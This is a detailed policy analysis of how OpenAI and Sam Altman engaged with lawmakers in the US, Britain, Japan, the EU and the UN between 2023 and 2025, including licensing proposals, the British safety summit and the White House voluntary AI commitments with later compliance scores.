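The industry was less united than Durbin's remark suggests. IBM wanted "precision regulation", by which Montgomery meant strict rules for the riskiest uses of AI and assessments of their impact on people. She pointed to the EU's AI Act as a good model and argued that existing regulators could start at once. Graham kept interrupting her until she said she did not think there should be a new agency. In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote on Twitter that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". In Brussels, OpenAI had asked for much the same things as the rest of the industry, but it disagreed with at least two other AI companies on licensing.

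Marcus proposed the strictest regulation. He wanted a safety review before anyone offered a product to 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products already on the market. ChatGPT had about that many users by then, so his review, unlike Altman's licence, would have covered products like it.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for AI legislation. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) quotes Blumenthal as calling it the first tough and comprehensive blueprint for enforceable protections. He hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

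The framework has five aims, according to CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University: licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection of consumers and children. The first aim closely matches what Altman had told Kennedy. The oversight body would also have the power to audit companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*.

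The senators' proposal differed from Altman's in two ways that mattered to OpenAI. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) quotes their plan to require licences for companies that develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)". GPT-4 was OpenAI's best current product, but Altman had said in May and June that licensing should be for future models. The senators also extended the requirement to models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, which is closer to Montgomery's approach than to Altman's.

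The other departure was on lawsuits. The framework would let people sue AI companies for breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. The companies could not defend themselves with Section 230, the American law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Hawley had suggested lawsuits at the hearing, where he said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman never claimed that Section 230 protected OpenAI, but in his written answers he had asked for a liability system that divided responsibility among AI developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users. He had also warned that overly strict liability could lead to heavily censored products.

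If Altman had written the framework, he would presumably have excluded GPT-4. Blumenthal and Hawley took an idea he had made respectable and used it for a tougher law than he had requested. Altman mainly influenced which regulatory tool the framework used.

The framework never became law. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents, still described it as a proposal, based on a copy from September 2024. The framework's failure is weak evidence about the companies' power, because Congress fails to pass most of what its members propose. Durbin told the witnesses that the founders had designed the Senate to "slow things down". Congress had not passed a national privacy law either, even though industry had been asking for one, as Senator Chris Coons pointed out at the hearing.

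### A fellow from OpenAI and the closed forums

Politico's investigation raised the possibility of a more direct influence on the framework. A fellow working on AI in Blumenthal's office had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress. The fellow's salary came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government, and not from OpenAI. Horizon's main early funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. American law allows non-profits to pay for such fellows, and other groups also do so.

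Blumenthal's spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, but said the senator "makes his own, independent decisions on policy" and puts consumers' interests ahead of industry's. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme does not pursue particular policies or steer fellows to particular offices. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest because fellows might write rules that affect their backers.

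The investigation establishes where the fellow had worked, but not what the fellow did for Blumenthal. Even if the fellow worked on the framework, it hardly favoured their former employer, since it named GPT-4 as a model that would need a licence. Critics who think licensing protects large companies might argue that OpenAI would still have benefited.

The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organised his own inquiry, a series of "AI Insight Forums" that began in September 2023. Altman had talked to him in May about regulation and China's progress in AI. The first forum brought together senators, AI researchers and the heads of the largest technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Union and civil rights leaders also attended, as did Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who thinks talk of distant catastrophes distracts lawmakers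 from harms AI already causes. Photographs of the forum show at least two Horizon fellows, who worked for Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich.

Schumer closed the forum to journalists and the public. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that critics objected to senators taking advice largely from executives who stood to profit, and doubted those executives' professed support for regulation. Closing the forum also made it harder to trace who influenced whom. Readers can follow an idea from Marcus to Graham to Altman in the transcript of the May hearing, but they can't do the same for the forum.

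### Expertise and self-interest

Congress needed technical help. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members did not understand AI, and that this might not stop them from regulating it. Politico found that supporters and critics of the Horizon fellowships agreed that Congress had too few staff with technical knowledge. Altman knew things that few people outside the leading laboratories knew. Before releasing GPT-4, for instance, OpenAI had arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. Someone drafting a law would want advice like Altman's comparison of computing power and capability as thresholds.

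Much of what Altman offered was less useful than that. A bill written by ChatGPT to name a post office after Ted Lieu shows that the model writes well, but it teaches legislators little about how to regulate it. At the hearing, Altman said that privacy law and military uses were far outside his expertise, and he offered to work with the senators on a new liability framework. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run the new agency, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. The exchange was harmless, but it shows how easily a Congress without expertise could come to rely on a company for both rules and regulators.

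Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that licensing and testing could benefit established companies like Altman's. "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder," she said. Raji likewise told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench the companies able to cope with it. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the costs would fall on companies with vast resources, helping smaller competitors whose less dangerous systems needed no licence.

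Levine and Raji are probably both right, but about different competitors. A start-up building a modest product would have stayed below the threshold and might have gained a little. A company trying to catch up with OpenAI would have reached the threshold just as it became a serious rival, and would then have needed the government's permission to continue. Altman told Booker that very few companies could afford to train the most advanced models, so a licence would have raised a barrier that was already high. The size of the increase would have depended on where Congress set the threshold and how quickly the agency worked.

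At the hearing, Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said it might burden small companies with rules that only a company like his could handle, and that the pressure "should be on us" and on Google. Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. He described a system that looks active but in practice only keeps out "the little players". Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, thought an agency would be helpless without money and scientists, and told the companies' representatives that "you guys will run circles around 'em".

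Altman's motives are harder to judge than the likely effects. He had favoured regulation since at least 2015, when OpenAI had no products to protect, so he did not invent the position to defend ChatGPT's lead. In a blog post that year, he wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". If he counted OpenAI among the good guys, he would have seen little conflict between the public interest and a rule that helped the company.

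### The opposite answer in 2025

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race with China. The chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to a machine transcript on Coconote. He also called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

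Altman was unenthusiastic even about voluntary standards. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the four witnesses whether the country needed standards from NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), three of them, including Microsoft's Brad Smith, said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Two years earlier, he had written to the Senate that OpenAI strongly supported NIST's work on managing AI risks. He now suggested that industry could work out the right standards on its own, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*.

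In 2023 Altman himself proposed that models must pass government tests before release. That is prior approval, although his defenders could point out that Cruz asked in 2025 about a "heavy-handed" process, which someone can oppose while still favouring a light one. Both Graham in 2023 and Cruz in 2025 asked leading questions, and Altman readily agreed with each. But politeness cannot explain the whole change, because he had included licensing in his written testimony before Graham spoke.

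The reversal fits poorly with both explanations of his earlier position. If he had wanted licences chiefly to hold back competitors, he gave them up while OpenAI still had competitors. Concern about the danger should have given him stronger reasons for licensing by 2025, because he had told Hirono that it was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, and the models were now considerably closer to that. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, noted that his testimony barely mentioned safety. Goldman also noted changes at OpenAI, where about half of the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and nearly a fifth of the company now worked in sales.

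The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, which had changed in two years. This is the simplest explanation, and it fits both hearings. In 2023 senators from both parties regretted having left social media alone and wanted to hear that AI companies would accept rules. In 2025 the chairman called standards a "code word for regulation" and wanted to hear about beating China.

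This makes 2023 a doubtful precedent for planners who expect a leading developer to support strict rules once the next breakthrough has alarmed people. OpenAI asked for licences six months after ChatGPT's release, but Altman withdrew his support less than two years later, when Congress had still not passed the law he had asked for.

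## Altman's international tour, spring 2023

Altman put his case to foreign leaders in the same months as his visits to Washington. He went to Tokyo in April and spent about four weeks of May and June on a world tour. 80 Level's *OpenAI CEO To Go on Global Tour* reports that, when he announced the tour, he invited users and developers to meet him in 16 cities. The New York Times later counted 17, and OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023) gives a final total of 25 cities in 22 countries. OpenAI says he and his colleagues also met "dozens of senior policymakers and heads of state".

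Some stops produced little that can be compared with later policy. In New Delhi on 7 June, where he was due to meet Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Altman said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea" and suggested health care as one use, Phartiyal (2023) reported for Bloomberg. This advice was so general that almost any later Indian spending on AI would match it. In Singapore on 13 June, he spoke to at least 1,000 people at an event co-hosted by a government agency, according to SMU, the university where it took place. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Asia tour* (2023) also lists Israel, Jordan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Indonesia and Australia on his itinerary.

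More is known about his dealings with Japan, Britain, the EU and the United Nations.

| Date (2023) | Whom Altman met | What he or OpenAI wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Fumio Kishida, Japan's prime minister | An office in Japan and more business there | The G7, with Japan in the chair, began talks on generative AI in May |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, together with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic | No published request | Britain announced a safety summit on 7 June and early access to models on 12 June |
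| May and early June | EU regulators; Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission; Emmanuel Macron, president of France | Changes to the AI Act's "high-risk" rules | The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, with duties for makers of foundation models |
| Before 12 June | António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and his senior managers | An international agency for the most powerful AI | Guterres welcomed the idea on 12 June and later launched an advisory body |

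In each case the action followed the meeting, but the officials may have been planning it already.

### Japan and the G7

After a short meeting with Kishida, Altman said he hoped to open an office in Japan and "build something great for Japanese people" (The Japan Times, 2023). The Japanese government said the two men had discussed the merits of AI and its risks to privacy and copyright (Komiya and Sugiyama, 2023).

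Japan was chairing the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and was about to host its digital ministers. On the day of Altman's visit, ANI's *ChatGPT developer willing to open office in Japan amid concern over use* (2023) reported that the ministers would probably discuss the dangers of AI at their meeting in late April, so AI was on the G7's agenda before Altman saw Kishida. The G7's leaders took up the subject at Hiroshima in May and started the "Hiroshima AI process", a series of talks on generative AI. Altman could have made Kishida keener on the subject, but none of his known requests concerned the G7. ChatGPT's popularity and Italy's ban on it ten days before the visit are more likely reasons for the ministers' interest.

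Altman's visit to Tokyo may have affected Japanese policy before he met Prime Minister Kishida. On the morning of the meeting, the chief cabinet secretary, Hirokazu Matsuno, said that Japan would consider using ChatGPT in government if it could resolve concerns about privacy and cybersecurity. Aaj News' *Japan eyes AI adoption as OpenAI CEO visits PM Kishida* (2023) places his remarks shortly before the meeting. Altman was already in Tokyo, and his visit may well have prompted the statement. A researcher who took the meeting as the treatment would miss this possible anticipation effect and count the statement as something Japan did without Altman's influence.

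A year later, OpenAI opened a Tokyo office and announced a version of GPT-4 for Japanese (OpenAI, 2024). The company made that decision itself, so the opening is weak evidence of its influence on the government.

### Sunak, the summit and early access

Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks from disinformation to "existential threats" and refers to voluntary measures the companies were considering. The three executives agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million of initial funding. The statement does not mention a summit or access to models.

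Both followed within three weeks. On 7 June, the UK Government's press release *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* promised a meeting on AI safety that autumn. On 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which draws on people with knowledge of the meeting, suggests that Sunak did more of the persuading than the companies did, although the dates alone might imply that they talked him into a summit. After some polite conversation about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He invited them to a summit that Britain was planning and got each of them to agree to early access.

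The dates in the account don't fit, however. Sunak is said to have asked why the three had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but according to the press release of 7 June, that warning came out the previous week, after the Downing Street meeting. Sunak may have heard about the declaration before its release. Or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations, in which case they could also be wrong about when he first mentioned the summit.

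Sunak's representative for the summit, the technology investor Matt Clifford, later told MPs that the prime minister had decided to hold it "in the summer". This suggests June more than May, although Clifford was not asked for a date. He also explained the reasons in his evidence, which is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. Nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do.

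The British government was already interested in AI safety before the Downing Street meeting, having set up the Taskforce about a month earlier. But its AI white paper in March had hardly discussed existential risk, so the government's emphasis must have changed during the spring. The meeting came too late to explain most of this change. Earlier, less formal contact with the companies might explain some of it, since Clifford helped to design the Taskforce that spring and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, according to TIME's profile of him.

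The early access probably came out of the meeting, at Sunak's request. The origin of the summit is less certain. The government announced it two weeks after the meeting, without a date or venue, so officials could have had the idea either before the meeting or just after it. No known evidence shows that the companies asked for a summit.

The companies had more influence over what "early or priority access" meant. They negotiated the wording with the government, but the two sides left the technical details open. British officials then asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The companies considered this out of the question. The officials dropped the request once it became clear that they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. They did get the companies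 to promise not to keep logs of the tests, since logs might have helped a developer hide unsafe behaviour.

TIME reports that officials thought it far more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to antagonise them and risk losing access. By January 2025 the Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute and had tested at least three leading models before their release, but it still had no legal power to demand a model.

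### The threat to leave the EU

Altman also spoke at University College London on the day he met Sunak. On the sidelines, he told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He had met EU regulators on the tour and still had "a lot" of criticisms, mainly of the "high-risk" category, which OpenAI had been contesting since 2022.

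Altman's words were milder than the headlines. He called the law "not inherently flawed" and said "there are technical limits to what's possible", which is reasonable for a developer to tell a legislator. But according to Quartz, he also said the current draft would be over-regulation and that he had heard it was going to change. Mentioning a possible exit at that moment looks like bargaining, whether or not he meant it as that.

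Some European politicians took Altman's London remark as pressure. The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, wrote on Twitter the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", Malay Mail (2023) reported. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, said that Altman might win individual changes but would not alter the law's general direction, according to The Decoder (2023). On 26 May, two days after the remark, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave". DailyAI links the reversal to a backlash on social media.

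The remark seems to have gained OpenAI nothing in the Parliament. EU lawmakers had added rules for makers of foundation models before Altman spoke (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and the Parliament kept such rules in the position it adopted on 14 June. According to Perrigo, these companies would have to assess risks, prevent their models from generating illegal content, and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. The Parliament did drop the high-risk label for general-purpose systems, but it was already moving towards separate duties for them, so the London remark is a poor explanation for this change.

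Altman's private meetings might have mattered more. He reportedly cancelled a visit to Brussels that week, but by 7 June he had met von der Leyen, according to The New York Times. He also met politicians from France, Germany, Spain and Poland. Lagodinsky complained that Altman was pushing his agenda in individual countries. Those countries' governments still had to negotiate the final law with the Parliament. Little is publicly known about what Altman asked for in these meetings.

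### An international agency for AI

Two days before the London meetings, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Brockman and Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023), a proposal for international regulation. They wrote that AI systems might exceed experts in most fields within ten years and that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons.

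The new agency would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict their deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use might help enforce the rules. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make it law. The founders also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grew each year, or that governments might set up a project for them to join.

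Like the licence Altman had proposed to the Senate six days earlier, the agency would not have covered OpenAI's existing products. The founders thought the risks of current systems were similar to those of other internet technologies. They opposed licences and audits for models below "a significant capability threshold".

Stewart (2023), a nuclear specialist, soon criticized the comparison with nuclear power in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. One difficulty is that uranium is a physical material inspectors can measure, while a trained model is a set of files that someone can copy. Tracking computing power could help an agency find a company training a very large model, but would be much less useful for finding a stolen copy of one.

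Guterres was more enthusiastic, saying at a press conference on 12 June that he would be "favourable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He valued the IAEA for its expertise and its regulatory powers, even if these were limited. According to the United Nations transcript, Altman had recently attended a meeting of Guterres's senior managers, where they were "seriously discussing these questions".

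Guterres's support for the agency was the closest any senior official came during the tour to endorsing an OpenAI proposal. OpenAI had published the idea only three weeks earlier, and Altman had just spoken to the people around Guterres, so Altman may well have influenced the endorsement. But Guterres said that people had already discussed such an agency on "different platforms". He also observed that AI developers were now the first to call for regulation, but that it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean".

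Guterres's support also had limited practical value, because only the UN's member states could create an agency. He could appoint advisers, and he said at the same press conference that he would set up a high-level advisory body on AI after a UN summit in September. He launched it later that year, according to the United Nations' *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*. OpenAI had asked for inspectors rather than advisers, and it is unclear whether Guterres had planned the body before he met Altman.

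Altman was in Tokyo again on the day Guterres spoke. He said his tour of capitals had left him "quite optimistic" about global coordination, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI CEO says ‘optimistic’ on global AI coordination* (2023). At the end of June, OpenAI reported that the policymakers he had met were open to a global framework for powerful future systems and wanted safety commitments from the leading companies. OpenAI had recommended such commitments as the first step in May.

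## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

The White House seems to have raised voluntary commitments with the companies before OpenAI recommended them in public. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben Buchanan, who became President Biden's special adviser on AI the next month, said on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that the administration had called the meeting "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments". He said this a year later, knowing how the talks had ended. But the idea certainly existed by 24 May, when the joint statement with Sunak mentioned voluntary measures the companies were considering.

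The invitation to the meeting conveyed Biden's expectation that "companies like yours must make sure their products are safe" before releasing them, according to Reuters' *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023). Biden joined the meeting briefly and repeated the point, according to the official readout from the White House (2023). A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023), lists three main subjects, all of which reappeared in the July text: making AI systems more transparent, evaluating their safety, and securing them against attack.

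All four companies declined to answer detailed questions about the meeting's outcome, according to Fox Business' *Tech companies silent on details of AI meeting with Biden, Harris*. OpenAI and Microsoft probably arrived with much the same message, since Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, commented on drafts of each other's memos.

The companies asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity threats and best practices. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet for the July announcement, mentions this request but gives no date or guest list for the meeting. It is the only step that the fact sheet credits to the companies. They had an obvious interest in the subject, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the product. The request may have strengthened the security pledges, but security was already on the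 agenda on 4 May.

The administration also consulted people outside the industry. Biden met AI experts in San Francisco in June, and officials discussed the commitments with 20 other governments. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July, two months after the chief executives' visit. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, said in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that the companies should join the discussion but "should not be leading the conversation".

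On 21 July the four companies returned to the White House with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a chatbot start-up, and announced eight commitments.

### Who wrote the text

Accounts of the drafting differ slightly. OpenAI called it a process "coordinated by the White House". The fact sheet says both that the administration "secured" the commitments and that the companies had "chosen" to undertake them. Buchanan said in the podcast that after the May meeting "we then worked with them on those commitments", and that in July the companies "came back" with the result. In a CSIS conversation published as *International AI Policy* (2024), he described the commitments as "input from our industry".

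Press accounts don't settle the matter either. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) attributes the commitments to "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying". The phrase suggests that companies lobbied officials, but the next sentence describes Biden and Harris warning the executives, so officials may have lobbied the companies. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted a New York Times story under the headline *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*.

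In an interview that Fortune published as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, an Associated Press reporter asked Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, whether any of the commitments were harder to get. Prabhakar named none, and answered that the realities of the market limit how far individual companies can go. Her answer suggests that there was some resistance, but doesn't indicate to what. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, talked to reporters about enforcement and a next round of commitments. None of the three officials said in these interviews who wrote the first draft, what the companies objected to, or what changed before the signing.

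The companies' influence may show in what the finished text leaves out. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it has no rule for when a company may publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Meta had done this with some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signatories were reluctant, sometimes citing the risk of misuse, so Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the seven companies had not reached a consensus. The text also doesn't require a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing.

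A voluntary agreement gives each company a veto, because it can refuse to sign. If the White House wanted all seven companies to sign, the text could go no further on each point than the least willing company would accept. On the day of the signing, Smith said that Microsoft also supported licensing, a national registry of high-risk systems and checks on the identity of customers, none of which is in the commitments. The New York Times story called the result largely "the lowest common denominator". The companies' vetoes could have limited the text just as much if White House staff had written all of it.

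Buchanan credited civil society groups with one of the ideas in the commitments, that companies should publish reports on their models' abilities and risks.

### The eight pledges and the scope clause

The full text is about three pages long. The first pledge concerns red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm.

| Pledge | Main content | Only for models "in scope"? |
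|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test major releases, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, self-copying and bias | Yes |
| 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum for safety standards, and work towards sharing information on dangerous capabilities | No |
| 3. Security of weights | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and from the company's own staff | Yes |
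| 4. Reports from outsiders | Reward people who find and disclose weaknesses | Yes |
| 5. Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or records of origin for AI-made sound and images, and tools to recognise them | Yes |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish each major model's capabilities, limitations, safety tests and effects on society | Yes |
| 7. Research on social harms | Study bias and privacy, protect children, support safety teams | No |
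| 8. Social benefits | Develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education | No |

A scope clause at the top of the July text limits pledges about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists OpenAI's GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of models that a new one would have to surpass. Five of the eight pledges therefore covered no model that was publicly available on the day of the signing.

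Excluding existing models is reasonable for the pledge on testing before release, since it was too late to do that testing. The exclusion is harder to justify for security. The third pledge protects unreleased model weights, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's weights, but the scope clause still excluded GPT-4. OpenAI presumably guarded those weights anyway, though it didn't promise the White House that it would.

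Like OpenAI's earlier proposals in Brussels, in the Senate and for an international agency, the clause spared current products. But the other companies had the same interest, and the officials did not say who proposed the clause.

Under the July wording, a company behind the frontier could also release one model after another, each better than its last but weaker than GPT-4, without triggering any of the five pledges. This became awkward in September, when eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the best one "produced by the company making the commitment", so the pledges now applied to a company that trailed OpenAI as soon as it improved on its own best model.

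Other changes in September loosened the text. Companies would do their red-teaming and share information in ways consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations". They would look for each listed danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new sentence in the introduction states that different companies have different responsibilities. Judging only from the wording, these qualifiers may have been requested by firms that sell software to other businesses and hold their data, as several of the newcomers do.

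The fact sheets described broader commitments than the text of the commitments contained. According to the July fact sheet, users would know "when content is AI generated", but the pledge covers only sound and images. Ee and O'Brien noted that this left out written disinformation, and that nobody had explained whether the reason was technical or political. The fact sheet also said the companies agreed that they should release weights only after considering security risks, whereas the text addresses theft and other unsanctioned releases. Most people who heard about the commitments would have heard the fact sheet's version.

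### How much was new to OpenAI

Experts told The New York Times that the companies' practices already reflected the commitments. Bloomberg Government made the weaker claim that the package "formalizes and expands" some existing measures. OpenAI's release of GPT-4, four months before the signing, allows a rough check of these claims for that company.

OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4, which included outside tests by the Alignment Research Center, already covered much of what the red-teaming pledge describes. The pledge's list of risks includes a model's ability to copy itself, which Altman had given the Senate in May as an example of something to test for. The pledge added a promise to do such testing for every major release in scope and to cover a set list of risks.

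The pledge on public reporting required even less change from OpenAI. With GPT-4, OpenAI had published a 98-page technical report, as well as the system card that Altman later sent to Senator Kennedy. The report caused some controversy because it left out the model's size, its design and how OpenAI had trained it. The pledge did not require these details, so OpenAI could have kept it by publishing much the same documents for its next model.

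The pledge on marking AI content was more demanding. Companies promised to "develop" systems for this, but the pledge exempts products introduced before the watermarking is ready. OpenAI had already suggested watermarks to EU officials in 2022 as an alternative to a high-risk label. Buchanan said in June 2024 that the companies had made substantial progress on the technology over the past year.

The information-sharing pledge also led four of the seven signatories to found an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days later. Bloomberg's description therefore fits OpenAI better. The company had already been doing most of the testing and reporting, and it took on some new work on marking content and sharing information. The same pledges could have meant a much bigger change for a signatory that had never published a system card.

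OpenAI published a progress report on the commitments shortly before the British summit in autumn 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, it said it evaluated models before release according to its own safety framework and its "voluntary commitments". These statements show that OpenAI still had the pledges in mind, but not that it acted differently because of them.

### Scores for sixteen companies

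Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They scored 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They used the wording of the commitments to derive 30 indicators, such as "external red-teaming" and "insider threat detection program". A company received one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers used evidence up to the end of 2024 and ignored press reports and leaks.

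Two team members independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. For instance, it is hard to decide what counts as "protecting children". Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

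The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. They averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scored zero in the text and 100% in the tables. Either way, most companies had published nothing that earned a point. The average for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses was 34%, which is more surprising because a reward scheme only works if people know about it.

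The average score of 53% is less impressive than it sounds. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made sound and images, but many got full points because they had no models that make either. All 16 also got the point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies how to test AI. A company could get five of the 30 points in these two ways.

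The scores do not show that the pledges worked for the leading companies and failed for the rest, because Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, after it had signed. They did not score what the companies had published by July 2023, and they had no comparison group of developers that never signed. OpenAI's 83% could consist almost entirely of things it was already doing when it released GPT-4.

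Differences in disclosure could also explain much of this pattern. Only the sixth pledge requires companies to publish anything about how they behave. A firm with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero on security, even though keeping security measures secret can be sensible. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have large communications and policy teams and publish a great deal, so it is unclear whether they keep their promises better than Palantir does or only document them better.

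The pledges also suited some companies' business more than others'. Several of the September signatories mostly build products on other firms' models, so they had few weights to protect and less reason to red-team. Being a frontier developer is therefore a confounder, because it led the White House to invite a company first, made joining the Forum attractive, and probably raised the company's score.

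Inflection signed with the first group in July 2023 but never joined the Forum, and it scored 37%, about the same as Adobe or Stability AI. Signing early therefore explains little of the July signatories' high average of 69%. Forum membership directly helped companies with one indicator, on sharing information about risks, but the gap between members and non-members is equivalent to about ten indicators. Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, seven months before the evidence ended, so they may well have done most of what earned their scores before joining.

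Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that the first signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they have done for each pledge and whether they would have done it anyway. They also discuss an earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, who asked the first seven companies and got answers from all but Inflection. In those answers, which were also self-reported, Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing.

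### The case for pledges

Officials defended the commitments mainly as something they could get quickly. Buchanan said that Biden and Zients had insisted early on that "we cannot move at typical government speed on this issue". The companies signed the commitments eleven weeks after the May meeting. The executive order came almost six months after that meeting, and Congress had passed no comparable law when Buchanan gave his interview. In September the White House called the pledges "one immediate step" and a "bridge to government action".

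The administration also lacked the legal power to order much of what the companies promised. Buchanan said it could not require watermarks or make companies publicly disclose what data they had trained their models on. The United States had no national privacy law like the one that let Italy's regulator block ChatGPT. Zients said the government would use "every lever" to enforce the promises but added, "we do need legislation."

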